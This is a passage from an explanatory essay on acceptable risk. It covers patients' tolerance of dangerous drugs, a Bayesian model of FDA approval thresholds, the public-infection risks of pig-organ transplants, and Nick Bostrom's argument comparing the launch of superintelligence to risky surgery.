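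The median answer was 1% for people with multiple system atrophy and 0.055% for people with Parkinson's. The difference is in the direction the baselines predict, but the groups were so small that it could be due to chance.

The size of the answers is harder to explain. Suppose someone with multiple system atrophy has five years left and the cure would give her 20. Her acceptable-risk threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. To justify a limit of 1%, she would have to value each remaining year with the disease as much as almost four years after the cure. Some people may value their remaining time with their families that highly. Others may have doubted that the cure would come, or been disturbed by the thought of dying the same day by their own choice.

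Patients' answers also varied enormously around the median. A quarter of the people with multiple system atrophy would accept a risk of at least 25%, and another quarter would accept no more than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. One patient in each group refused any risk at all, even of the most bearable side effects. Nobody can measure a limit of one in 100,000 very accurately, since few people have a feeling for how it differs from one in 10,000, but these patients clearly wanted to take very little risk. A rule based on the belief that dying people have nothing to lose would suit some patients well and others not at all.

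Cancer patients are divided too. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a 2025 choice experiment, surveyed people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors can often control for years but rarely cure. It found that patients would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from a cell therapy in exchange for two more years without a relapse, if the therapy brought no risk of hospitalisation for severe side effects and only minor limits on daily life.

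But the 8% figure describes only the patients who were willing to trade. A second group mostly chose whichever treatment was least likely to kill them, and a third group gave largely uninformative answers. The traders tended to be younger than the second group and were more likely to have college degrees. Quoting 8% as the risk appetite of "myeloma patients" therefore leaves out the patients who would object to it most.

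People with ALS, which usually kills within a few years, were prominent in the right-to-try campaign, but their willingness to take risks has been measured less well. *A Systematic Review of Attributes Influencing Preferences for Treatments and Interventions* found in 2025 that they care about safety, reliability, ease of use and keeping their independence. It gives no figure for how much risk they would take, and recommends choice experiments as a next step. The ALS patients who lobbied Congress may have been unusually willing to take risks, as may the MS patients who testified about natalizumab.

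Among people with MS, risk tolerance again varies widely. Neurology Reviews' *What Therapy-Related Risks Can Patients With MS Tolerate?* (2017) reports on a national survey in which older and more disabled patients, who have less to lose, appeared to tolerate more risk. Yet two neurologists commenting on research into MS patients' attitudes worried that "so many patients are apparently averse to any level of risk" when the benefits looked reasonable (Cleveland Clinic's *A Window Into Patients’ Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies*).

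### Appetite and mistaken belief

Patients may ask for a dangerous drug out of false hope rather than a willingness to take large risks, and such hope is common. In a survey of about 1,200 Americans having chemotherapy for incurable cancers, 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not understand that the treatment was not at all likely to cure them.

Choice experiments partly avoid this problem because they state the odds. When someone in a survey accepts an 8% risk for two extra years, no company has misled her about either figure. Her hopes may still lead her to assume that she will be one of the lucky ones, and she may accept more or less risk than she would if offered the real drug.

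To help people grasp the numbers, *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* compared each risk with everyday events that were about equally likely. It asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how much they would want to stay on a drug. Their willingness dropped steeply when the yearly risk of a serious side effect reached one in 100, so they could at least tell a large risk from a small one.

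Mistakes can also make patients too cautious. One group of natalizumab patients estimated their own risk of PML, on average, at many times the true figure. Such a patient might refuse a drug that she would take if she knew the odds. Correcting patients' beliefs therefore would not always make them want less access, and it would be unfair to treat every request for a risky drug as false hope while taking every refusal at face value.

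A regulator who wants to respect patients' appetite for risk can ask them which trade-offs they would accept, and use the evidence to estimate the probabilities. If a choice experiment showed that patients accept, say, a 2% risk of death for another year of life, the FDA would judge from the trial data whether a drug meets that standard. Patients could not demand a drug based on a mistaken belief that it works, but the agency could no longer refuse one just because its staff were less willing to take risks than the patients.

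### How many useless drugs should pass?

The FDA must also decide how sure it needs to be that a drug works. By convention, a trial gives a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, the one in 40 mentioned earlier. A stricter standard would stop more useless drugs but also reject more good ones, unless trials were larger and slower. Both errors hurt patients, and the balance between them should depend on the disease.

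In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) use Bayesian decision analysis to work out what the balance should be. They start with a probability that the drug works, assign a level of harm to each kind of error, and choose the trial with the least expected harm. They count only harm to health, not financial costs.

Let q be the chance that the drug works. Let c1 be the harm to each patient if the FDA approves a useless drug with side effects, and c2 the harm to each patient if it rejects a good one. The trial produces a score, z, which measures how much better the treated patients did than those on placebo, relative to the expected random variation. z will be around 0 for a useless drug and around some higher number, m, for a good one. The larger the trial, the higher m is. The FDA approves the drug if z is above a cutoff, λ.

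Leaving aside harm during the trial, the expected harm per patient is

(1 − q) × c1 × P(z > λ if the drug is useless) + q × c2 × P(z < λ if the drug works).

Raising the cutoff makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where a tiny further increase would add as much harm as it removes, which happens at

λ = m/2 − (1/m) × ln[q × c2 / ((1 − q) × c1)].

If a drug is as likely to work as not and the two errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between 0 and m. As the disease gets worse, c2 rises and the cutoff falls. The false-positive rate is the chance that a useless drug scores above the cutoff λ.

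Montazerhodjat and Lo take their costs from a study of the burden of disease in the United States, which rates conditions from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death. They set c1 at 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment, and c2 at the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume q is 50%.

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. In the best trial for that disease, m is about 2.83, so the cutoff is 2.83/2 − ln(10.1)/2.83, or about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. More than a quarter of useless drugs would score above 0.6.

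The method also sets the size of the trial. A larger trial reduces the chance of a wrong decision, but it exposes more participants to a drug that may not work and makes other patients wait longer for it if it does. The optimal trial in the model is therefore smaller for deadlier diseases.

| Disease | Severity | Participants per group | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
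| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 2,374 | 1.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the work, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and about two times too lenient for prostate cancer. The paper therefore supports a looser threshold for some diseases and a stricter one for others.

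If half the drugs tested for pancreatic cancer work, a false-positive rate of 27.9% would mean that about 22% of the drugs that pass are useless, compared with about 3% under a conventional trial that detects 90% of good drugs. Patients might still prefer the model's trial, because it would miss only about one good drug in 80 instead of one in ten.

### How far to trust the 27.9%

The result depends heavily on the chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if this chance were 60% instead of 50%, the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer would jump to 51.2%. A rate above 50% puts the cutoff below zero, so the FDA could approve a drug even if patients who took it did slightly worse than those on placebo. Few doctors would accept that, which suggests that the exact figures deserve less trust than the general pattern.

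The model also assumes that a good drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but most cancer drugs remove only part of it. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed a fifth of the burden, the same formulas would give a false-positive rate of about 6%, which is more than twice the usual standard but far below 27.9%.

Later work on late-stage cancers more cautiously assumed that each drug had a 35% chance of working and that a good one would extend patients' remaining life by 30%. The researchers still got 26.6% for pancreatic cancer, partly because they counted the time it takes to recruit patients and follow them until they die. For brain cancer they got 48%, but this fell to 19% when they cut the chance of success to 20%. These results still support a looser standard for deadly cancers, although the percentages depend heavily on the assumptions.

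Companies would also respond to a looser standard. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion to the company. If the company privately believes its drug is useless, a 2.5% chance of passing is worth $25 million, so it would not run the trial. A 27.9% chance is worth $279 million, so it would. More useless drugs would enter trials, the chance that a given drug works would fall, and 27.9% would no longer be the right standard. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) includes such incentives in a model of FDA policy. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) also warns that the mix of drugs may change as sponsors adapt, and predicts that Bayesian estimates will become accurate only after the mix stabilizes.

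The FDA has become more open to Bayesian methods in general. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on using them in drug trials, for example to combine new results with evidence from outside the trial. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that, in return for this flexibility, companies must do more to show in advance that the design is sound. Better use of earlier evidence could improve the estimate of whether a drug works, but the agency would still need another way to decide how bad a side effect is compared with a missed cure.

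### A common scale of harm

Barbara Crooks had only to compare her life on natalizumab, including the chance of PML, with her life without it. She did not need to know how bad other people found their MS. But an agency that sets one threshold for everyone with a disease has to add up gains and losses to different people, so it needs a scale that can measure both one patient's side effects and another's lost years.

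Montazerhodjat and Lo use the scale from the burden-of-disease study, which rates mild anaemia at 0.005 and the last phase of an untreated cancer at 0.519. The scale lets them compare very different diseases, but somebody had to decide that an hour of one condition is as bad as two hours of another, and a patient may disagree with the rating of her own condition. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients advise the FDA on how serious each of the two errors is, with doctors, companies and others perhaps joining later. The board would have to agree on figures for a group of patients who might differ by a factor of thousands in the risks they accept, if they resemble the people with multiple system atrophy.

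Averages also depend on whom they include. The 1.2% threshold for prostate cancer covers all men with the disease, many of whom will live for years and die of something else. For late-stage prostate cancer, the threshold was 23.3% in the later analysis. A dying man would face a stricter standard under the first calculation only because it groups him with healthier men. Separate thresholds for each stage would help him, but people at the same stage would still disagree about how much risk to accept.

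The model assumes that every patient takes an approved drug, so it counts the side effects of a useless one against them all. In practice, cautious patients can refuse the drug, while bold patients usually cannot buy one that the FDA has rejected. That is a reason to set the threshold closer to what bold patients would choose, as long as cautious patients know what they are refusing. The FDA brought natalizumab back on roughly those terms, with a prominent warning and a rule that patients discuss the risks with a doctor before the first infusion. A looser threshold would make such warnings more important, because approval alone would be weaker evidence that a drug works.

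## Pig-organ transplants: a dying patient's choice that could infect others

A person with MS who thinks natalizumab is too dangerous can refuse it, and other patients who take it don't put her in danger. But a pig organ could carry a virus into the person who receives it, and the virus could then spread to people who would never have agreed to the operation.

Xenotransplantation means treating people with living cells, tissues or organs from animals. Surgeons want to use it because human organs are scarce. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and an average of 12 die each day before they get one, according to HealthDay's *'I'm Amazed Every Day'* (2026). Early attempts used apes and monkeys. Johnson's *Existing Ethical Tensions in Xenotransplantation* reports that six people given baboon kidneys in the 1960s lived for 19 to 98 days, and that Baby Fae, an infant given a baboon's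 heart in 1984, lived for 20 days. Researchers now prefer pigs, which breed quickly, have organs of about the right size and are less likely than monkeys to carry viruses that infect humans.

### From one pig to an epidemic

An epidemic would have to start with a virus in the pig. Breeders can clear a herd of many known viruses, but nobody can test for undiscovered ones. Retroviruses, which include HIV, insert their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. Pigs carry porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) in their own DNA, so ordinary breeding can't remove them.

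The operation then gives the virus unusually good conditions for infecting a human. The organ bypasses the skin and other barriers, and it may stay in the body for years. The patient also takes drugs to suppress the immune system, which would otherwise destroy the organ.

Human blood can inactivate PERVs, but the U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001) warns that the virus becomes resistant after passing through human cells once. Genetic engineering could weaken this defence further. Scientists breed pigs without a sugar that human antibodies attack, because the attack can destroy a pig organ within hours. But the same antibodies may help to stop PERVs, according to *Position Paper of the Ethics Committee of the International Xenotransplantation Association* (Sykes, d'Apice and Sandrin, 2004), so removing the sugar could also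 protect the virus.

Inside the patient, the virus might mutate or combine with human retroviruses until it could pass from person to person. In *Starting clinical trials of xenotransplantation*, Welin thinks it would most probably spread through blood and other body fluids. If it stayed dormant for years, as HIV does, the patient could infect others long before anyone knew of the illness.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In 1997, researchers reported that PERVs could infect human cells in a laboratory. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* reports that a study two years later found no infection in 160 patients who had been exposed to living pig tissue. Even with no cases among 160 people, each patient's chance of infection could still be as high as 1.9%. These patients had received pig cells or had their blood passed through a pig organ outside the body, which is much less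 exposure than living for years with a pig's kidney. An infected patient would start an epidemic only if the virus could spread between people, and there is no useful estimate of how likely that is.

The risk to the public also grows with the number of operations. If each transplant had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic, a surgeon with one dying patient might reasonably consider the risk negligible, but 10,000 transplants a year would start about one epidemic a year on average.

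### Who can consent for the public?

In *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (February 1998), Bach, Fishman and colleagues called for a moratorium on all xenotransplantation in humans. At a federal conference covered by Lisa Seachrist for BioWorld, Fritz Bach, himself a transplant surgeon, said that a patient's consent was not enough, because the public would share the risk and needed some way to agree to it.

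Bach and his colleagues called xenotransplantation the inverse of immunisation, because a pig organ may help its recipient but puts the population at risk, while a vaccine protects the population but occasionally harms someone who takes it.

They did not want a permanent ban. In the plan Welin describes, the public would first discuss how to monitor and restrict patients. Surgeons would next run small trials for a couple of years, then stop while researchers looked for infections, probably for several more years. Larger trials would follow only if the researchers found none.

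Daniel Salomon, a transplant researcher at the conference, agreed with everything in the paper except its conclusion. He thought the public discussion was already under way and could continue without a moratorium. This is a fair objection if the operations work, because patients who need them would die during a moratorium. A moratorium in 1998 would have led to few deaths, since nobody could yet keep a pig organ working in a person for long, but one today would lead to more.

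A harder problem is deciding who counts as the public. An epidemic that began in Boston could reach every country, so Johnson cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that the relevant community is global. She adds that people in poor countries would share the danger but could rarely afford a transplant, and that a truly democratic worldwide process would probably refuse permission.

Even a worldwide vote would not produce consent in the medical sense. A majority vote would still impose the risk on everyone who voted no, and if the decision had to be unanimous, one person could block a treatment that might save thousands. Bach's demand makes more sense as a call for a fair way to impose a risk on people, including some who object.

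Governments and researchers have tried smaller versions. Canada and Australia held public consultations, and Cheng (2015) reports that Australia's medical research council imposed a five-year moratorium on clinical trials after a national inquiry. *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society* (Kögel and Marckmann, 2020) describes a citizens' conference in Germany that met over three weekends. The participants decided that the benefits outweighed the risks if regulation was strict, and some changed their minds as they learned more. Their view deserves weight because they had studied the subject, but nobody had authorised them to accept a risk for the rest of the world.

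### Can a tiny risk block a life-saving operation?

People already live with the danger of animal viruses. Farmers kill hundreds of millions of pigs a year, and in 1998 and 1999 the Nipah virus spread from pigs to people in Malaysia and killed more than 100. Yet farmers can keep pigs without the consent of everyone a virus might infect. *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation* argues that if transplants pose no greater risk to the population than living near animals does, restricting them would needlessly deny patients a great benefit.

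But even a very small risk can matter when the harm is large enough. Suppose a transplant saves one life but could start an epidemic that would kill a million people. If every death counts equally, the transplant does more harm than good on average when the chance of an epidemic is above one in a million. Doctors would have to follow about three million recipients without seeing an epidemic to show from experience alone that the risk was lower.

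Regulators could not get that evidence before the first operation. They could either forbid xenotransplantation indefinitely, or allow a few transplants while trying to keep viruses out of the pigs and catch any infection early.

### Clean herds and lifelong monitoring

The FDA had already stopped all trials of pig tissue in October 1997, after researchers discovered that PERVs could infect human cells. Before resuming, companies had to develop tests for PERVs in pig tissue and in patients, and tell patients about the finding. The agency then let trials restart one at a time.

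The Public Health Service's guideline of 2001 set out a much longer list of precautions.

| Group | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Pigs | Closed herds behind barriers against infection; caesarean births where possible; regular testing; no wild or slaughterhouse animals |
| Recipients | Lifelong check-ups and stored samples, even if the organ fails; no donation of blood, tissue, eggs or sperm; an autopsy after death |
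| Sexual partners and others exposed to the recipient's body fluids | No donation of blood or tissue; prompt reporting of unexplained illness |
| Companies and hospitals | Infection control; counselling for patients and their families; records and samples kept for 50 years |

The guideline is advisory, but the FDA can stop a trial whose risks it finds unreasonable. The FDA still uses the guideline and has asked to extend its record-keeping provisions (FDA, 2025).

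The FDA was much stricter about organs from monkeys and apes. In 1999 it told researchers not to submit proposals for such transplants until they had enough information about the risks, and said it would put inadequate proposals on hold. Johnson says this effectively banned them. Some monkey viruses were already known to cause lasting infections in people, and HIV had shown how badly a virus from primates could spread.

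In 2000 Welin wrote that breeders could not eliminate PERVs because they were part of the pig's genome. The company eGenesis now edits that genome to inactivate them. This removes the best-known danger but does not address other viruses.

### The right to walk away

Monitoring conflicts with a basic rule of medical research that participants may leave a study at any time without giving a reason. Someone with a pig kidney could leave and still carry a pig virus, even after surgeons had removed the kidney. Sykes and colleagues accept that requiring lifelong monitoring effectively takes away the right to withdraw, and they note that nobody had the means to enforce it. They raise the possibility that governments could deny certain services to patients who break their promises.

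Welin would make monitoring a legal duty. Patients could leave the part of a study that investigates, say, organ rejection, but not the part that protects the public. He would also let doctors ask patients, before the operation, to agree to restrictions on sex or having children. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics had rejected such demands in 1996 as unacceptable and unlikely to work.

*Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials* (Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon, 2025) would let patients refuse further monitoring. Under its recommendations, researchers should explain that monitoring protects other people, but if a patient leaves and later develops suspicious symptoms, public health officials can use their ordinary powers. Those powers might come too late to contain the most worrying kind of virus, one that spreads before it causes symptoms.

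Welin's division seems right in principle. The right to withdraw protects people from being used in research against their will, and it need not include a right to expose others to infection. But legal force may not work well in practice. Patients who fear quarantine have a reason to hide a fever, and those who have moved abroad may be impossible to trace. Sykes and colleagues also worried that surgeons would set up in countries with few rules and attract foreign patients, who could then go home without telling anyone about their pig organs.

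The patient's family and partners have even less say. Maschke and colleagues oppose forcing them to accept monitoring, because researchers have no authority over people who have not joined a trial. A wife can refuse blood tests, but she can avoid exposure only by changing how she lives with her husband. Johnson points out that a future partner may not know the patient when he has the operation. *Close contacts of xenograft recipients* (Hurst, 2024) calls for educating close contacts and seeking their informed authorisation. That would give them more say than the wider public has, but it remains unclear what should happen if one of them refuses to authorise a transplant that could save the patient's life.

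### David Bennett's heart

On January 7, 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted the heart of a pig with ten genetic edits into David Bennett, a 57-year-old man with terminal heart failure. A machine outside his body had been circulating and oxygenating his blood. *World first pig‐to‐human cardiac xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, 2022) reports that the FDA had authorised the operation as compassionate use.

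Doctors had ruled out a human heart for Bennett. According to *The history of cardiac xenotransplantation*, one reason was his record of not following medical advice. That record should have counted against a pig heart too, because protecting the public depended on him cooperating with doctors for the rest of his life.

At first the heart worked well, and he came off the machine within four days. On day 20, a blood test found DNA from pig cytomegalovirus, although the donor pig had tested negative before the operation. The heart began to fail, and he went back on the machine on day 49. Doctors withdrew support on day 60. *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* describes the full course of his illness.

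The virus may have contributed to Bennett's death. *The prevention strategies of swine viruses related to xenotransplantation* describes an experiment in which pig hearts carrying the virus lasted less than 30 days in baboons, compared with 195 days for hearts without it. But the damage to Bennett's heart also looked like rejection by antibodies, and antibodies that doctors gave him as treatment may have made it worse.

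Tests found no PERV infection, even though his pig's ten edits had not inactivated those viruses, and no pig virus is known to have spread from him to anyone else. That is reassuring, but two months is a short time to look for a virus that might stay dormant for years. The screening failure is more troubling, because pig cytomegalovirus is common and well known, and the researchers had tested for it. An undiscovered virus could also pass the screen.

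Bennett's case also shows that a patient's poor prognosis does less to justify a transplant when other people share the risk. Because he was dying, he could reasonably accept almost any danger to himself, but his condition did not reduce the danger to everyone else. It also made him less likely to live long enough for the transplant to be worth that danger. Sykes and colleagues had argued years earlier that briefly extending a dying patient's life would be hard to justify given the risk to society. They wanted patients who had no reasonable alternatives but were still well enough to benefit, and few people with failing hearts meet both conditions.

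A second man, Lawrence Faucette, received a pig heart at Maryland and also died. Cooper and Cozzi (2024), in *Clinical Pig Heart Xenotransplantation*, call his death a significant setback but note that the first person to receive a human heart, in 1967, lived 18 days, and the same surgeon's second patient lived 19 months.

### Kidneys and the first formal trials

Pig kidneys have lasted longer. The first living recipient, Richard Slayman, died of heart disease 52 days after his operation at Massachusetts General Hospital in March 2024, and an autopsy found no evident rejection. Tim Andrews, 66, received one there in January 2025, also under compassionate use. Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026) reports that he lived without dialysis for 271 days. Doctors reduced his immunosuppressive drugs after about six months because of an infection, and the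 kidney's blood vessels later became damaged. He went back to dialysis and received a human kidney in January 2026. His doctors detected no pig viruses or other pig infections.

Andrews was in less immediate danger than Bennett because dialysis could keep him alive, but his prospects were poor. Hindustan Times' *Pig kidney kept man off dialysis for 9 months* reports an estimated 9% chance that he would get a human kidney within five years, and a more than 40% risk that he would die or be removed from the waiting list.

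International Business Times' *Genetically Engineered Pig Kidneys Show Success In Human Transplant Trials* (2026) reports that five people had received eGenesis kidneys at the hospital. The company says three of the kidneys worked for more than eight months without rejection, though Andrews, who must have had one of the three, had needed treatment for an early episode of rejection. In November 2026, Molly Falco, 58, became the first person known to have lived for a year with a pig kidney. She still tires easily, but she can drive and cook for her family again.

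United Therapeutics began a formal trial of pig kidneys in 2025. It has since started a second and won permission for a small trial of pig hearts. eGenesis is due to begin a trial in 33 patients at ten American hospitals in January 2027 and hopes to sell its kidneys by the end of 2029.

These trials should show whether a pig kidney is better for the patient than dialysis, but they will show much less about the danger to everyone else. Even if none of the 33 patients catches a pig virus, the chance of infection could still be as high as 9% per patient, judging by the trial alone. A kidney that works for ten years also gives any virus in it that long to adapt. And if the FDA approves pig kidneys for sale, thousands of people could receive them each year, many of whom could have lived for years on dialysis.

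### What the patient's consent could not settle

These operations went ahead without the kind of public decision that Bach wanted. The American government held open meetings and received more than 140 written comments on its draft guideline, but the *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper* says that public engagement about xenotransplantation trials has still not been systematic. In practice, the FDA accepted a small risk on the world's behalf and required precautions. Those precautions work only if an infection starts in one known patient and spreads slowly enough for doctors to contain it, and not every catastrophe would meet those conditions.

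The patient's willingness mattered only within those limits. Bennett could accept a pig heart because the FDA thought the risk to others was manageable. If he had asked for a baboon's heart, the agency's policy would have stood in his way, even though he would have been just as close to death and just as willing to take the risk.

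## The argument that building superintelligence is like risky surgery

David Bennett's surgeons put strangers at a small risk to help one man. Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on everyone alive, so the people put at risk are also the patients. Bostrom is a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the worry that AI could wipe out humanity. His 2026 paper shocked some people who knew that book, because he argues that a large chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting.

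Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom objects that not building superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she might live several more months, with her daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rising. Bypass surgery is much more likely than waiting to kill her today, but if it works, she gains many years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people's youthful vigour.

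Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive at the time, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. He put off an analysis that includes those generations and says he may never write it.

### A 97% chance of death

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is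 therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only raised remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if each year were also twice as good.

As with the dying woman's drug, the formula assumes that everyone who survives the gamble gets the benefit. Suppose a superintelligence that doesn't kill us has a one in ten chance of ending ageing and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. Survivors could then expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the threshold would drop to 77%. If the chance were one in 100, the threshold would be 25%.

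Valuing future years less also lowers the threshold. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year of life worth 3% less than the year before. Centuries of extra life are then worth little today, so the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%.

The hope of longer life also matters in economic models of AI risk. Bostrom summarises *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner can tolerate much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates, because extra money matters less to people as they get richer, while extra years keep much of their value.

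Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-off danger of launching advanced AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who want to survive should accept a higher risk. Bostrom's figure of 97% for acceptable risk is far higher, partly because he leaves out people not yet born.

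### When to operate

Humanity could wait for better safety research before building superintelligence, much as a heart patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom next models how long the wait should be.

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 the lower rate after a successful one, and k the rate at which safety research reduces P, the chance that the launch kills everyone. A longer wait improves the odds of surviving the launch, but more people die before it. The gain and the loss balance when

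P = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

While the risk is above this level, it is better to wait. With 40 years of remaining life, m0 is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105, and it is best to launch when the risk falls to 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, reaching that level takes about eight months.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
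|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The table shows Bostrom's results, but corrects 14.3 years in his paper to 31.4, a mistake that one of his readers spotted. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, it makes AI safe enough without a long wait, and if it is very slow, most people will die before it helps them.

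Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, so Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He combines this with the 3% discount rate and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance that it kills everyone is still 21%.

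The waits in the table are probably too short, because they assume that 2.5% of people die each year, or about 200 million. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. People may have 40 years left on average, but most face little danger of dying until near the end of that time. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, instead of 18.6%. If the risk started at 20%, the wait would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

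### Hurrying to the harbour

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest just after a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, researchers reduce the risk by 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, by which time the quick gains are over and the risk is 26%.

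Bostrom thinks it can be better to build the system sooner, because research goes faster once it exists. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build superintelligence quickly, then be prepared to pause before fully deploying it.

Launching sooner leaves less time to reduce the risk. Suppose that the system would normally be ready in five years, that the starting risk is 50%, and that researchers reduce it by 5% a year in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is to skip those five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with 20% if developers waited the five years and then paused for just as long. In a world of eight billion people, the difference is about 470 million expected deaths, whereas about 310 million people die in five years at present rates. Counting deaths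 alone, skipping the five years therefore does more harm than good. It comes out ahead in the model partly because its death rate is high and partly because each year after the launch counts double.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He worries that a clumsy pause could push research into military projects or less careful countries, or could turn into a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to spend its head start on extra precautions, but he thinks any lead is currently only a few months.

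### Six months, 40 years and 70 years

These models describe an average person, but Bostrom acknowledges that real people's interests conflict. He thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long.

The table below applies his rules to three people, each with a constant death rate. The last column assumes a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year.

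| Expected life without superintelligence | Threshold if success brings 1,400 years | Threshold if success adds 20 years | Chance of surviving a two-year delay | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 99.96% | 98% | 2% | None |
| 40 years | 97% | 33% | 95% | 9.4 years |
| 70 years | 95% | 22% | 97% | 14 years |

If success brings 1,400 years, all three would accept almost any risk rather than give up superintelligence forever. The dying person's low baseline hardly matters, because even 70 years is short compared with 1,400. If success adds only 20 years, their baselines matter a great deal, as they did with the drug.

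Delay affects them differently even when the potential gain is enormous. Suppose the risk is 20% today and will be 16% in two years. If the launch happens now, each of them can expect 1,120 years. If it happens in two years, the person with 70 years left can expect 1,142, the person with 40 years left about 1,118, and the dying person only 22. The real gap is probably wider, since a healthy ten-year-old's chance of surviving two years is well above 97%.

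These figures overstate the dying person's prospects. A bypass works on the day of the operation, but after a successful launch somebody would still have to develop, test and deliver the cures. If that took two years, a person with six months left would have a 2% chance of living to receive one. If the cure then added 20 years, the dying person's threshold would be about 42% instead of 98%, and the threshold for someone with 40 years left would be 32%. Dying people would then have only slightly more reason to gamble than everyone else.

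### Priority for the worse off

Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the sick and the poor would gain most from one and their interests would get extra weight. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people have less time to wait, with fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

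The argument depends on who counts as badly off. On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because a failed launch would take away the rest of their 70 years, and the best launch date would be much later.

Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that long life seems unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their time, but people who won't trade more than a month for excellent health may not want to risk the rest of their lives on launching superintelligence.

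Another difficulty is that Bostrom decides who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If a failed launch kills a ten-year-old and an 80-year-old, the child will have had a much shorter life. Someone who cares most about preventing the worst lives could therefore give priority to children and ask for a longer wait.

### The patient decides for herself

A heart patient can learn the odds and refuse the operation. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery but leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a planner who adds up years of life should decide when to operate. Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

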